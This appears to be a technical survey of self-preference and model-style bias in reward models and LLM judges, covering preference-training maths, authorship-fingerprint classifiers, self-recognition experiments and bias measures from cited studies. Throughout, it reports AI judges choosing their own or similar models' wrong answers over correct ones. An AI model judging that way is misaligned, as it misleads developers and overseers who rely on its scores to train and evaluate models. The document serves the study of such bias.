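# Self-preference and model-specific style bias in reward models and LLM judges

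## What reward models and LLM judges do, and what counts as bias

Developers often train and rank large language models using scores from other language models. Some of these scorers are reward models, which learn from preference data to give a response a single number. Others are LLM judges, which are ordinary language models prompted to compare, score or check responses. Either kind can favour a response because of which model wrote it, or which model it sounds like, rather than because it is better. The best-known form of this bias is self-preference, where a judge favours its own responses more than their quality warrants.

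*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) gives an example in which a user asked for a list of "the blue items" without saying which items. GPT-4 replied that, as a language model, it could not see the objects around the user, then listed ten common blue things and asked for more context. GPT-3.5-Turbo only listed ten blue things. Wataoka and colleagues consider both responses high in quality, but the human vote went to the plain list. When the two models acted as judges, each preferred its own response. GPT-4 looks biased and GPT-3.5-Turbo looks accurate only when their choices are compared with the human vote.

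### How a reward model learns, and what it is for

Training starts from preference data. People, or sometimes another language model, read a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. The result, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, is a set of trios: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The developer then takes a copy of a language model, gives it a final layer that outputs a single number $r$, and adjusts the weights until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. No labeller ever supplies the number itself. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

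$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(y_{\text{rejected}}))$ over the dataset, so the loss is large when a rejected response outscores the chosen one.

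Only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt matters. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A reward model can lower its training loss by rewarding any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses, whether or not the feature has anything to do with quality. If one model wrote most of the chosen responses, that feature can be its phrasing. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, suspect that reward models pick up the stylistic signatures of the models behind their training data in this way. If a reward model adds one point for such phrasing, a response that contains it has a predicted 73% chance of beating an equally good response that doesn't, instead of 50%.

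In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model in training) writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. The usual objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started as, and the KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

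Best-of-N selection does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates N responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) recommends this technique for testing a reward model separately from reinforcement learning. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, applied it to coding and maths problems and found larger gains from the reward models that scored better on the benchmark. When several candidates are close in quality, even a small bonus for style can decide which one the user sees.

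Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. The best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Dividing the right-hand side by its total over all possible responses, $Z(x)$, makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from another. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

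$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

Minimising the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler implementation and more stable training. DPO also leaves no standalone reward model to inspect for bias. If an LLM judge labelled the pairs and favoured one model's style, DPO trains that bias directly into the policy.

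### Three ways to ask a judge

An LLM judge needs no training of its own, only a prompt, and the prompt's format determines the form of the verdict. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two responses and names the better one or declares a tie. In direct scoring, it reads one response and gives it a score, for instance out of ten. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of models, while separate scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge changes.

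A newer format breaks the task into yes/no criteria, called rubrics. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses some rubrics that a program can verify, such as "no commas". It also uses HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with 48,562 rubrics, some of which cover subjective qualities such as tone. Bias can give a response extra wins in pairwise comparison, extra points in direct scoring, or a pass on a rubric it failed.

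Two biases unrelated to authorship complicate nearly all of this work. One is position bias, a preference for a response because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave judges two GPT-3.5 answers to the same question and then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) still found the problem in *Who Judges Matters*, where swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs for a panel of four open-weight judges. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and count contradictory verdicts as a tie, but this also discards any real preference the judge had on that pair.

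Length bias is a preference for longer responses, or sometimes for shorter ones. Fein and colleagues padded correct maths answers with extra words and found that an older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalised them.

### Four kinds of bias

A judge shows self-preference when it scores its own responses higher than other models' responses of the same quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated judge and two responses that an independent reference scores at 0.5. The judge gives 0.65 to the response it wrote and 0.40 to the other, so its self-preference is 0.25. A judge that overrates all models equally is lenient rather than self-preferring, so Pombal and colleagues compare how often a judge overrates itself with how often it overrates unrelated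 models.

Family preference is the same extra support for responses by other models in the judge's family, meaning models that one developer released as a series. A judge can favour its family without ranking it first. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, no judge scored its own text. The judge from the Yi 1.5 family gave Yi's responses an average of 0.497 points out of a possible 1 per comparison, while the three judges from other families gave them only 0.421.

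A standard reward model writes no responses, so it has none of its own to prefer. It can still have model-style bias, meaning that its score depends on how typical a response is of a particular model when quality is held fixed. For example, a reward model has this bias if it gives text higher or lower scores the more the text reads like Qwen's, whoever wrote it. Fein and colleagues measure something close to this, which they call "model-style reward sensitivity". They compute how likely a text is under one language model, subtract how likely it typically is under a panel of others, and check whether the reward changes with the difference. The subtraction removes whatever makes a text likely under all the models, but it does not by itself hold quality fixed, since a Qwen-like response might also be better.

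LLM judges can also have model-style bias, which in their case borders on self-preference. In the blue items example, a model from an unrelated developer might have opened with GPT-4's disclaimer and closed with GPT-4's request for context. If GPT-4 had then picked that response over an equally good plain list because it sounded like GPT-4, it would have been favouring another model's response for its resemblance to its own. Definitions differ on whether this counts as self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, acknowledge a broader definition that covers any output similar to the judge's own, but their experiments use only responses the judge wrote.

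There is evidence that judges favor similar models even outside their own family. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Across all the models tested, judges gave higher marks to those more similar to themselves, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. In one case, a Qwen2.5-72B judge passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Similarity here means overlap in mistakes, not in wording. A judge may pass a similar model's wrong answer because it would have made the same error, rather than because it prefers the answer's style.

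General style bias is a preference for a feature such as length or bold text, whichever model wrote it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tracks it by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. *RM-Bench* tests for it by having a language model rewrite detailed, formatted responses into plainer versions. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), each response comes in a short form, a detailed plain-text form, and a detailed form with Markdown formatting. The hard cases pair a correct response in a plainer form with an incorrect one in a fancier form. A reward model that fails these cases is biased toward presentation, but not necessarily toward a particular model's writing.

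This boundary is the hardest to keep in practice. Features like these are part of a model's style, and a classifier could use them to help guess who wrote a text. A judge that prefers bold text and also writes a lot of it will favour its own responses, and a study that does not control for formatting will record this as self-preference.

### When a judge is right to prefer itself

A judge can be right to prefer its own responses every time, for example when it answers every question better than a much weaker rival (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*). Chen and colleagues distinguish legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own response is better, from harmful self-preference, where the judge chooses its own response although it is worse. In their tests on maths, factual questions and code, models that were better at the task preferred themselves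 more often, and the strong models' preference was mostly legitimate.

Differences in quality can also hide a bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues simulate a judge that multiplies a response's true quality by 0.8 and adds 0.25 if the response is its own. If its own response has a true quality of 0.3 and a rival's has 0.6, the judge scores them 0.49 and 0.48. The judge appears even-handed because the scores are nearly equal, but it has ranked its own response above one twice as good.

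Measuring self-preference requires either two responses of equal quality or an outside standard for the difference between them. Equal quality is easy to arrange for very short answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt to name a colour of the rainbow, where "red" and "green" are equally right and a reward model should not strongly prefer either. Full-length responses from two different models are seldom equal in quality. The outside standard can be a correct answer, a human label or a panel of other judges, and on open-ended requests it reflects the tastes of the people or models that supply it. Wataoka and colleagues make a similar point about the blue items, where they say the final verdict reflects the evaluator's policy and stylistic preferences. In that case, GPT-4 counts as biased because it disagrees with a human vote about whether a disclaimer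 is worth reading.

### The first measurements

Zheng and colleagues named the effect "self-enhancement bias" in 2023, borrowing the term from social psychology. Six models answered the 80 two-turn questions of their benchmark, MT-Bench. LLM judges and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, then voted on pairs of answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the humans gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models, the data were limited and the differences were small, so Zheng and colleagues concluded that their study "cannot determine whether the models exhibit a self-enhancement bias". They added that a controlled study would be difficult because it is hard to rephrase a response in another model's style without changing its quality.

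Koo and colleagues wrote about "egocentric bias" the same year, a term that *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) includes in its list of judge biases; "self-preference" became common later. Several early studies, including one on news summaries by Panickssery and colleagues in 2024, compared the scores a judge gave its own text with the scores it gave to others. Roytburg and colleagues and Spiliopoulou and colleagues both object that this design cannot distinguish bias from better writing. Comparing a judge's scores with human ratings helps, but Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that the judge may score all text more generously than people do. Later work, such as that of Chen and colleagues, used maths, code and multiple-choice questions, where a correct answer shows which response is better.

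## Tests of whether a text reveals which model wrote it

A judge or reward model can favour a model's style only if that model's responses have a distinctive one. There is strong evidence that they do, and that a classifier trained for the job can detect it. Showing that a judge or reward model uses that style when it scores requires evidence about the scores themselves, because a classifier's accuracy doesn't measure this.

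### Classifiers that name the author

Researchers who study disputed authorship have long counted small features of writing, such as how often someone uses "of". McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to language models in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*. They counted short runs of words, characters and parts of speech, and trained a simple decision-tree classifier on the counts. On a dataset of texts by humans and two models, its F1 scores were 0.88 for humans, 0.94 for ChatGPT and 0.92 for Claude. (F1 combines the share of an author's texts that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that author, and 1 is perfect.) Within the LLaMA family, models of different sizes used parts of speech in nearly the same proportions, while models in the BigScience family differed markedly from each other.

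Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, used a neural network instead. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 responses from each. Their classifier was LLM2vec, a language model adapted to turn text into vectors, with an added final layer that had one output per candidate model. They fine-tuned it on the first 512 tokens of 10,000 responses from each model. It identified the source model for 97.1% of the held-out responses, compared with 20% for random guessing. For four smaller open-weight chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B), accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

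Every model answered the same prompts, so the classifier can't have identified them by topic. It also didn't depend on one kind of prompt, since accuracy stayed above 88% in every combination when Sun and colleagues trained it on responses from one of four prompt collections and tested it on another. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. Accuracy fell to 59.8% when the candidates were four sizes of Qwen 2.5, compared with 25% for guessing.

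A signature can also pass from one model to another through training data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's. A classifier told the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy, although both started from identical weights. A judge that favors one model's style might therefore also favor unrelated models trained on that model's output.

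*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on eight newer models, each from a different family, including Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1. Its classifier was 81.4% accurate, against 12.5% for guessing. That is lower than the earlier 97.1%, but the study had more candidate models, a simpler classifier (logistic regression) and less than a tenth as many responses per model. Pairs of Llama models were again harder to tell apart, with accuracy of 61% to 72% where guessing gives 50%. The study also compared three smaller "student" models with the larger "teachers" they were distilled from. The classifier told student from teacher 75% of the time for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair, so a distilled model doesn't always share its teacher's style.

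### Where the signal lies

Sun and colleagues tested which information the classifier relied on by removing one kind at a time from the text and training a new classifier on each altered version.

| What remained of the response | Five chat models (guessing: 20%) | Four smaller models (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Words only, in order | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| Words only, shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% |
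| Letters only, shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Markdown formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% |

The classifier can identify the model mostly from word choice. It was still right almost nine times in ten when the words in each response were shuffled. Even a logistic regression on single words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy for the chat models. Its most predictive phrases were ordinary ones, such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. The opening also matters a lot, since the first token alone allowed about 50% accuracy.

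Formatting helps reveal which model wrote a text, but classifiers can often identify the model without it. For the Markdown test, Sun and colleagues kept the headings, bullets and bold markers and replaced everything else with "xxx". Accuracy was still 73.1%. Yet when they asked the smaller models to answer in plain text, accuracy only fell from 96.3% to 91.4%. Modarres and colleagues found a similar pattern when they cut the openings and endings of responses and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy fell from 52% to 26% for a classifier that used only layout features, but only from 80% to 68% for one that used words and character sequences.

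The evidence that meaning also reveals the model is less clear. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase, translate and summarise the responses, and they conclude from the results that part of the signature lies in what a response says. But a paraphrase can keep the order of points, the level of detail and many of the original words, and a translation can keep all of these except the English words. Summaries remove far more, and accuracy on them dropped by almost 40 points. The classifier that reached 91.4% on paraphrases was also trained on paraphrases. Its accuracy shows that the information is still present, but not that a judge used to the original style, which gets no such retraining, would still notice it.

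Differences in content can also be differences in quality. When an LLM was asked to compare the responses, it described ChatGPT's as detailed and Claude's as concise, and a judge may be right to reward detail.

Models are easier to identify from their writing when the prompt leaves them more freedom. Modarres and colleagues trained their classifier on three prompt collections and tested it on a fourth. It was right 95% of the time on arguments and advice, 88% on creative writing and 85% on explanations, but only 36% on rewriting a given text and 39% on combining several sources. Each figure is based on 40 prompts, though the gap is large. Models can also be identified from their code. In one set of programs that all did the same job, *Code Fingerprints* (2026) identified Claude's by their explicit "if/elif" branches and GPT's by variable names such as "next_num".

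### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

Tests of whether a judge can recognize its own writing have given conflicting results. The judge has to rely on what it picked up in ordinary training, without having studied 10,000 labelled examples of its own writing.

Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could tell its own text from human writing. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) then tested a small model, Llama 3 8B, in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. The model wrote summaries of articles and continuations of existing texts, and later had to pick its own text when shown it next to one by a human or another model. It succeeded against human authors on all four datasets and against other models on three. However, its texts were often longer than the alternatives, and it was using length as a clue. When Ackerman and Panickssery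 trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model still usually beat chance against humans, but it mostly lost the ability to tell its own writing from that of other chat models.

The chat model also judged single texts, answering yes or no to whether it had written each one. It distinguished its own writing from human writing with 57%, 61%, 52% and 66% accuracy on the four datasets. Guessing gives 50%, and the 52% result was not statistically significant. The base model, without chat training, did no better than chance. The ability therefore probably comes from post-training, where the model may learn how chat assistants write in general.

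A larger related model gave similar results. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. It gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones, but it was about as confident that it had written its base model's summaries. When G. had the model write in character, it gave a probability of 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian and 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. These numbers are rough because each condition had only about 30 summaries. Still, the model seems to answer "yes" when a text sounds like an assistant, whoever wrote it.

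The best-known negative result comes from *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024), which adapts the idea of a bank's security question. Ten models wrote questions whose answers should later help them recognise themselves, and all ten answered a sample of the questions without knowing the purpose. Each model then saw a question with two, three or five answers and had to pick its own. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected from random choice. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models were picking whichever answer seemed best rather than recognising their own. When asked which answer they preferred, with no mention of authorship, the models showed much the same pattern.

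Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, also found that models had little ability to recognize their own writing. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote a tenth of the texts and then judged, for every text, whether they had written it. They were right 82% of the time on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

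A model can recognise its own writing and still score below that baseline. Suppose it judges 1,000 texts, correctly identifies all 100 of its own and wrongly claims 150 others. Its accuracy is 85%, which is below the baseline. F1 scores are better evidence of recognition. The model in this example would score 0.57, and answering "yes" to every text would score 0.18, while none of the ten models tested reached 0.30. They did no better when they had to choose the author from a list of all ten names. Their accuracy was between 10% and 11%, where random guessing would give 10%, and on the longer texts 97.7% of their guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts.

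### Why the tests disagree

Studies disagree partly because they compare a model's text with text from different sources. Chat models write more like each other than like people, so a test against human writing is easier to pass. The rest of the disagreement was difficult to sort out until *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models in several ways. It covered 21 models and four kinds of task: summaries, conversation, safety questions and code. The paired prompt said that the model had written one of two responses and asked, "Which response is your original output?" The single-text prompt said that half the responses in the pool were the model's own, so that always answering "no" would give no advantage.

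The paired test produced higher average accuracy but a much wider spread. Models did very well against weaker rivals and fell below chance against stronger ones, as GPT-3.5 had in the security-question test. St. Amand and colleagues then repeated the paired test but asked about quality instead of authorship. How often a model chose its own text when asked about authorship explained 61% to 89% of the variation in how often it did so when asked about quality, depending on the task.

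To control for quality, they related each model's accuracy to the gap between its rating and its rival's on Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes, and then estimated its accuracy against an equally rated rival. On pairs of texts, estimated accuracy averaged 60%, and 21 of 23 model configurations were above 50%. Qwen 3 80B reached 78%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75% and Claude Opus 4.1 72%. On single texts, the average was 54%. Qwen and Gemini fell to 51%, and Opus fell to 62%. Qwen therefore appears to have a strong ability when tested on pairs but almost none when tested on single texts.

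Even on the equal-rating estimate, a judge could score above 50% without recognising its own text. Equal ratings mean that human voters find two models equally good on average, but the judge may rate them differently. If it overrates its own responses for some reason other than recognition, and guesses that the response it rates higher is its own, self-preference would produce the apparent self-recognition. Length could also contribute, since St. Amand and colleagues did not control for it.

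Naming the author from a list is harder because the model must also identify its own name. In one reasoning trace collected by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5", reasoning that it had not been released yet. *AwarenessBench* (2026) separates these skills into two tasks. In the first, the model sees a human text beside one of its own and must identify which author it is. In the second, it uses such a pair as an example to match each text in a new pair to its author. The second skill would be enough for a judge to favour its own style, and even that might not be necessary.

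A model can also react to its own writing without being asked who wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five large chat models read responses to the same 20 prompts and measured the entropy of their predictions, which is how uncertain each model was about the next token. Every model had lower entropy on its own responses than on any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. A model's answer about who wrote a text doesn't necessarily reflect this signal. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3 8B usually assigned higher likelihood to its own text than to human text, but its answers about authorship barely tracked that difference, even though relying on it would mostly have made them more accurate. A judge could therefore fail a self-recognition test and still treat its own writing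 differently when scoring, or pass the test and ignore authorship when scoring. Finding out which happens requires experiments on the scores themselves, such as training a judge to recognise its own text and checking whether its preferences change.

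## Comparing a judge's verdicts with correct answers or outside judgements

A judge's self-win rate, meaning how often it picks its own response, isn't enough to establish bias, because its responses may be better. Researchers also need to know how often the judge's responses are better. They use answer keys and test programs to determine this for maths, code and factual questions, and usually rely on other models for open-ended requests.

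### From a win rate to a measure of bias

Roytburg and colleagues break the self-win rate down into three quantities. Acc is the share of prompts on which the judge's response is truly better than its rival's. LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own response on those prompts. ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the same average on the prompts where its own response is worse. The self-win rate is then

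$$\text{Acc}\cdot\text{LSP} + (1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{ILSP}$$

A judge that was always right would have a self-win rate equal to Acc. Bias is the difference between the actual rate and Acc:

$$\text{Bias} = (1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{ILSP} - \text{Acc}\cdot(1-\text{LSP})$$

Suppose a judge compares 100 of its own responses with a rival's. Its response is better in 60 pairs and it picks its own in 54 of them, so Acc is 0.6 and LSP is 0.9. Its response is worse in the other 40 and it picks its own in 20 of them, so ILSP is 0.5. The self-win rate is 0.74. Wrongly picking its own response raises that rate by 0.20 and wrongly picking the rival's lowers it by 0.06, so the bias is 0.14.

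The two parts offset each other, so a judge with no net bias can still make many harmful errors. For example, if Acc is 0.8, LSP is 0.9 and ILSP is 0.4, both parts equal 0.08 and the bias is zero, but the judge still picks its own response in 40% of the cases where that response is worse. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on ILSP.

Neither number is zero for a judge that can't tell good responses from bad ones. A judge that picks at random has an ILSP of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5 − Acc. If its rival's responses are better 90% of the time, the bias is 0.4, so a weak judge can appear to strongly prefer its own responses even when it has no such preference.

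### Tasks with correct answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues used three kinds of task where a program can check the answer: 500 competition maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (a sample of MMLU) and a set of Python programming tasks (MBPP+). The judges were eleven open-weight models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Every judge compared its own responses with those of the same seven opponents, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Earlier studies often gave each judge different opponents, which made the judges hard to compare.

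Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models that were better at a task chose their own responses more often (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82) and were more accurate judges (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90). Most of these better models' self-preference was correct. When exactly one of the two responses was right and the judge chose its own, Qwen2.5-72B's choice was correct in 97% of cases on maths, 84% on factual questions and 85% on code. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 52%, 33% and 53%.

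They then looked at the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right. The harmful rate is the share of these cases in which the judge still chose its own answer, and it corresponds to ILSP.

| Judge | Maths | Factual questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5% | 68.4% | 53.6% |
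| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4% | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.5% | 47.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |

On maths, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference was correct, yet its harmful rate was 86%. The first figure is a share of the judge's votes for itself, and the second is a share of the problems that only its opponent solved. Both can be high because a strong model rarely answers worse than a weak opponent, but usually votes for itself when it does. For example, a judge might solve 95 of 100 problems that only one of the two models solved. If it votes for itself on 93 of those 95 and on 4 of the other 5, then 96% of its votes for itself are correct and its harmful rate is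 80%.

Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that stronger models have a higher harmful rate. Their table supports this clearly for Qwen but less clearly for the rest. Llama's rate rises with size on factual questions but hardly changes on maths, and the two 70B Llama models differ by more than 20 points on both factual questions and code. The larger Gemma model has the higher rate only on maths.

The 86% for Qwen2.5-72B is also less reliable because it is an unweighted average over the seven opponents. The rate was exactly 100% against five of them, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. The five are weaker models that would seldom solve a problem Qwen2.5-72B had failed, so each 100% probably comes from a handful of problems. All of these verdicts were single letters given without written reasoning, and the rates fell when the judges could reason first.

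### Outside judges on open-ended tasks

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the verdicts of a panel of three models instead (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is the win rate a judge gives its own responses minus the win rate the panel gives them. This is the bias formula above, with the panel's verdict used as the correct answer. The tested judges came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to keep them separate from the panel, although Google makes both Gemma and Gemini. The test used 500 prompts each from AlpacaEval (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and a German-to-English translation set.

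In one comparison on AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B underrated its own responses by the panel's standard. It gave them a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B's, while the panel gave them 54.5%. Llama, judging the same pairs, gave them 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' verdicts would make Qwen appear to favour itself slightly.

The DBG score fell steeply as judges got larger. When Qwen 2.5 chat models of different sizes judged their own responses against Llama 3.1 70B's, the 0.5B model scored 41.7 points and the 14B model 2.1. In a pairing of two base models, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.6 points and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.4. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models judge quality better. Guessing probably explains much of the smallest model's score, because a judge choosing at random would score about 40 points against a rival that the panel prefers 90% of the time. When Roytburg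 and colleagues reanalysed the released AlpacaEval data, the 0.5B model's ILSP was 49.8%, almost exactly the 50% expected from random choices.

This seems to conflict with the finding that harmful self-preference grows with size. The formula explains part of the conflict, because a large model's response is seldom the worse one, so even a high ILSP adds little to its net bias. The tasks also matter. In the reanalysis, ILSP itself fell with size, from 37.6% for Qwen2.5-7B to 24.9% for the 14B model and 22.3% for the 32B model, whereas the same three models' harmful rates on maths had risen. This may be because a large model that gets a maths problem wrong is confident in its answer and marks the right one wrong, while an open-ended request seldom has a single correct answer.

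Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, didn't clearly do better or worse. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, each judging its own responses against Llama 3.1 70B's.

| Judge | Win rate it gave itself | Win rate from the panel | DBG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.8% | 60.2% | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 53.8% | 49.0% | 4.8 points |
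| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 93.0% | 92.4% | 0.6 points |

QwQ's low score partly reflects how the measure works. Chen, Wang and colleagues assume that a judge chooses its own response with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$, where $\delta$ is the response's lead in quality, $b$ is the judge's bias and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. An unbiased judge would choose it with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. The DBG score is the average of

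$$\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)$$

The same bias changes the win rate less when one response is much better than the other. A bias of 0.5 adds 12 points when the two responses are equally good, but less than 3 when the judge's own response would win 92.4% of the time anyway, as QwQ's did. If every prompt had the same quality gap, the bias $b$ would be about 0.09 for QwQ, 0.11 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.19 for the distilled model. The differences between the three models are also small enough to be chance, because there are only 500 prompts. If a judge and the panel disagree on a quarter of them, the standard error of the DBG score is about 2 points.

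### How far to trust the panel

The accuracy of a DBG score depends on the quality of the panel. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked their panel against human annotators on 100 AlpacaEval prompts answered by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model's overall win rate was 66% according to the panel and 63% according to the humans, but the panel and the humans agreed on only 74 of the 100 prompts. Many of the disagreements cancel out in the win rate, so the estimate of net bias may still be about right.

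The disagreements don't cancel out in ILSP, because it depends on knowing which response was worse for each prompt. If the smaller Llama had judged these pairs and agreed with the humans every time, it would still have chosen its own response in roughly a fifth of the cases where the panel preferred the larger model's. Its ILSP would then have been close to the 22.3% measured for Qwen2.5-32B.

Newer and stronger judges don't always agree closely either. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same 2,000 responses out of ten. The two judges' scores were within one point for 91% of the responses, but their rank correlation was only 0.66. Presumably most responses got similar scores, so small disagreements between the judges often changed which response ranked higher.

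Averaging over several judges removes errors only if the judges make different ones. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

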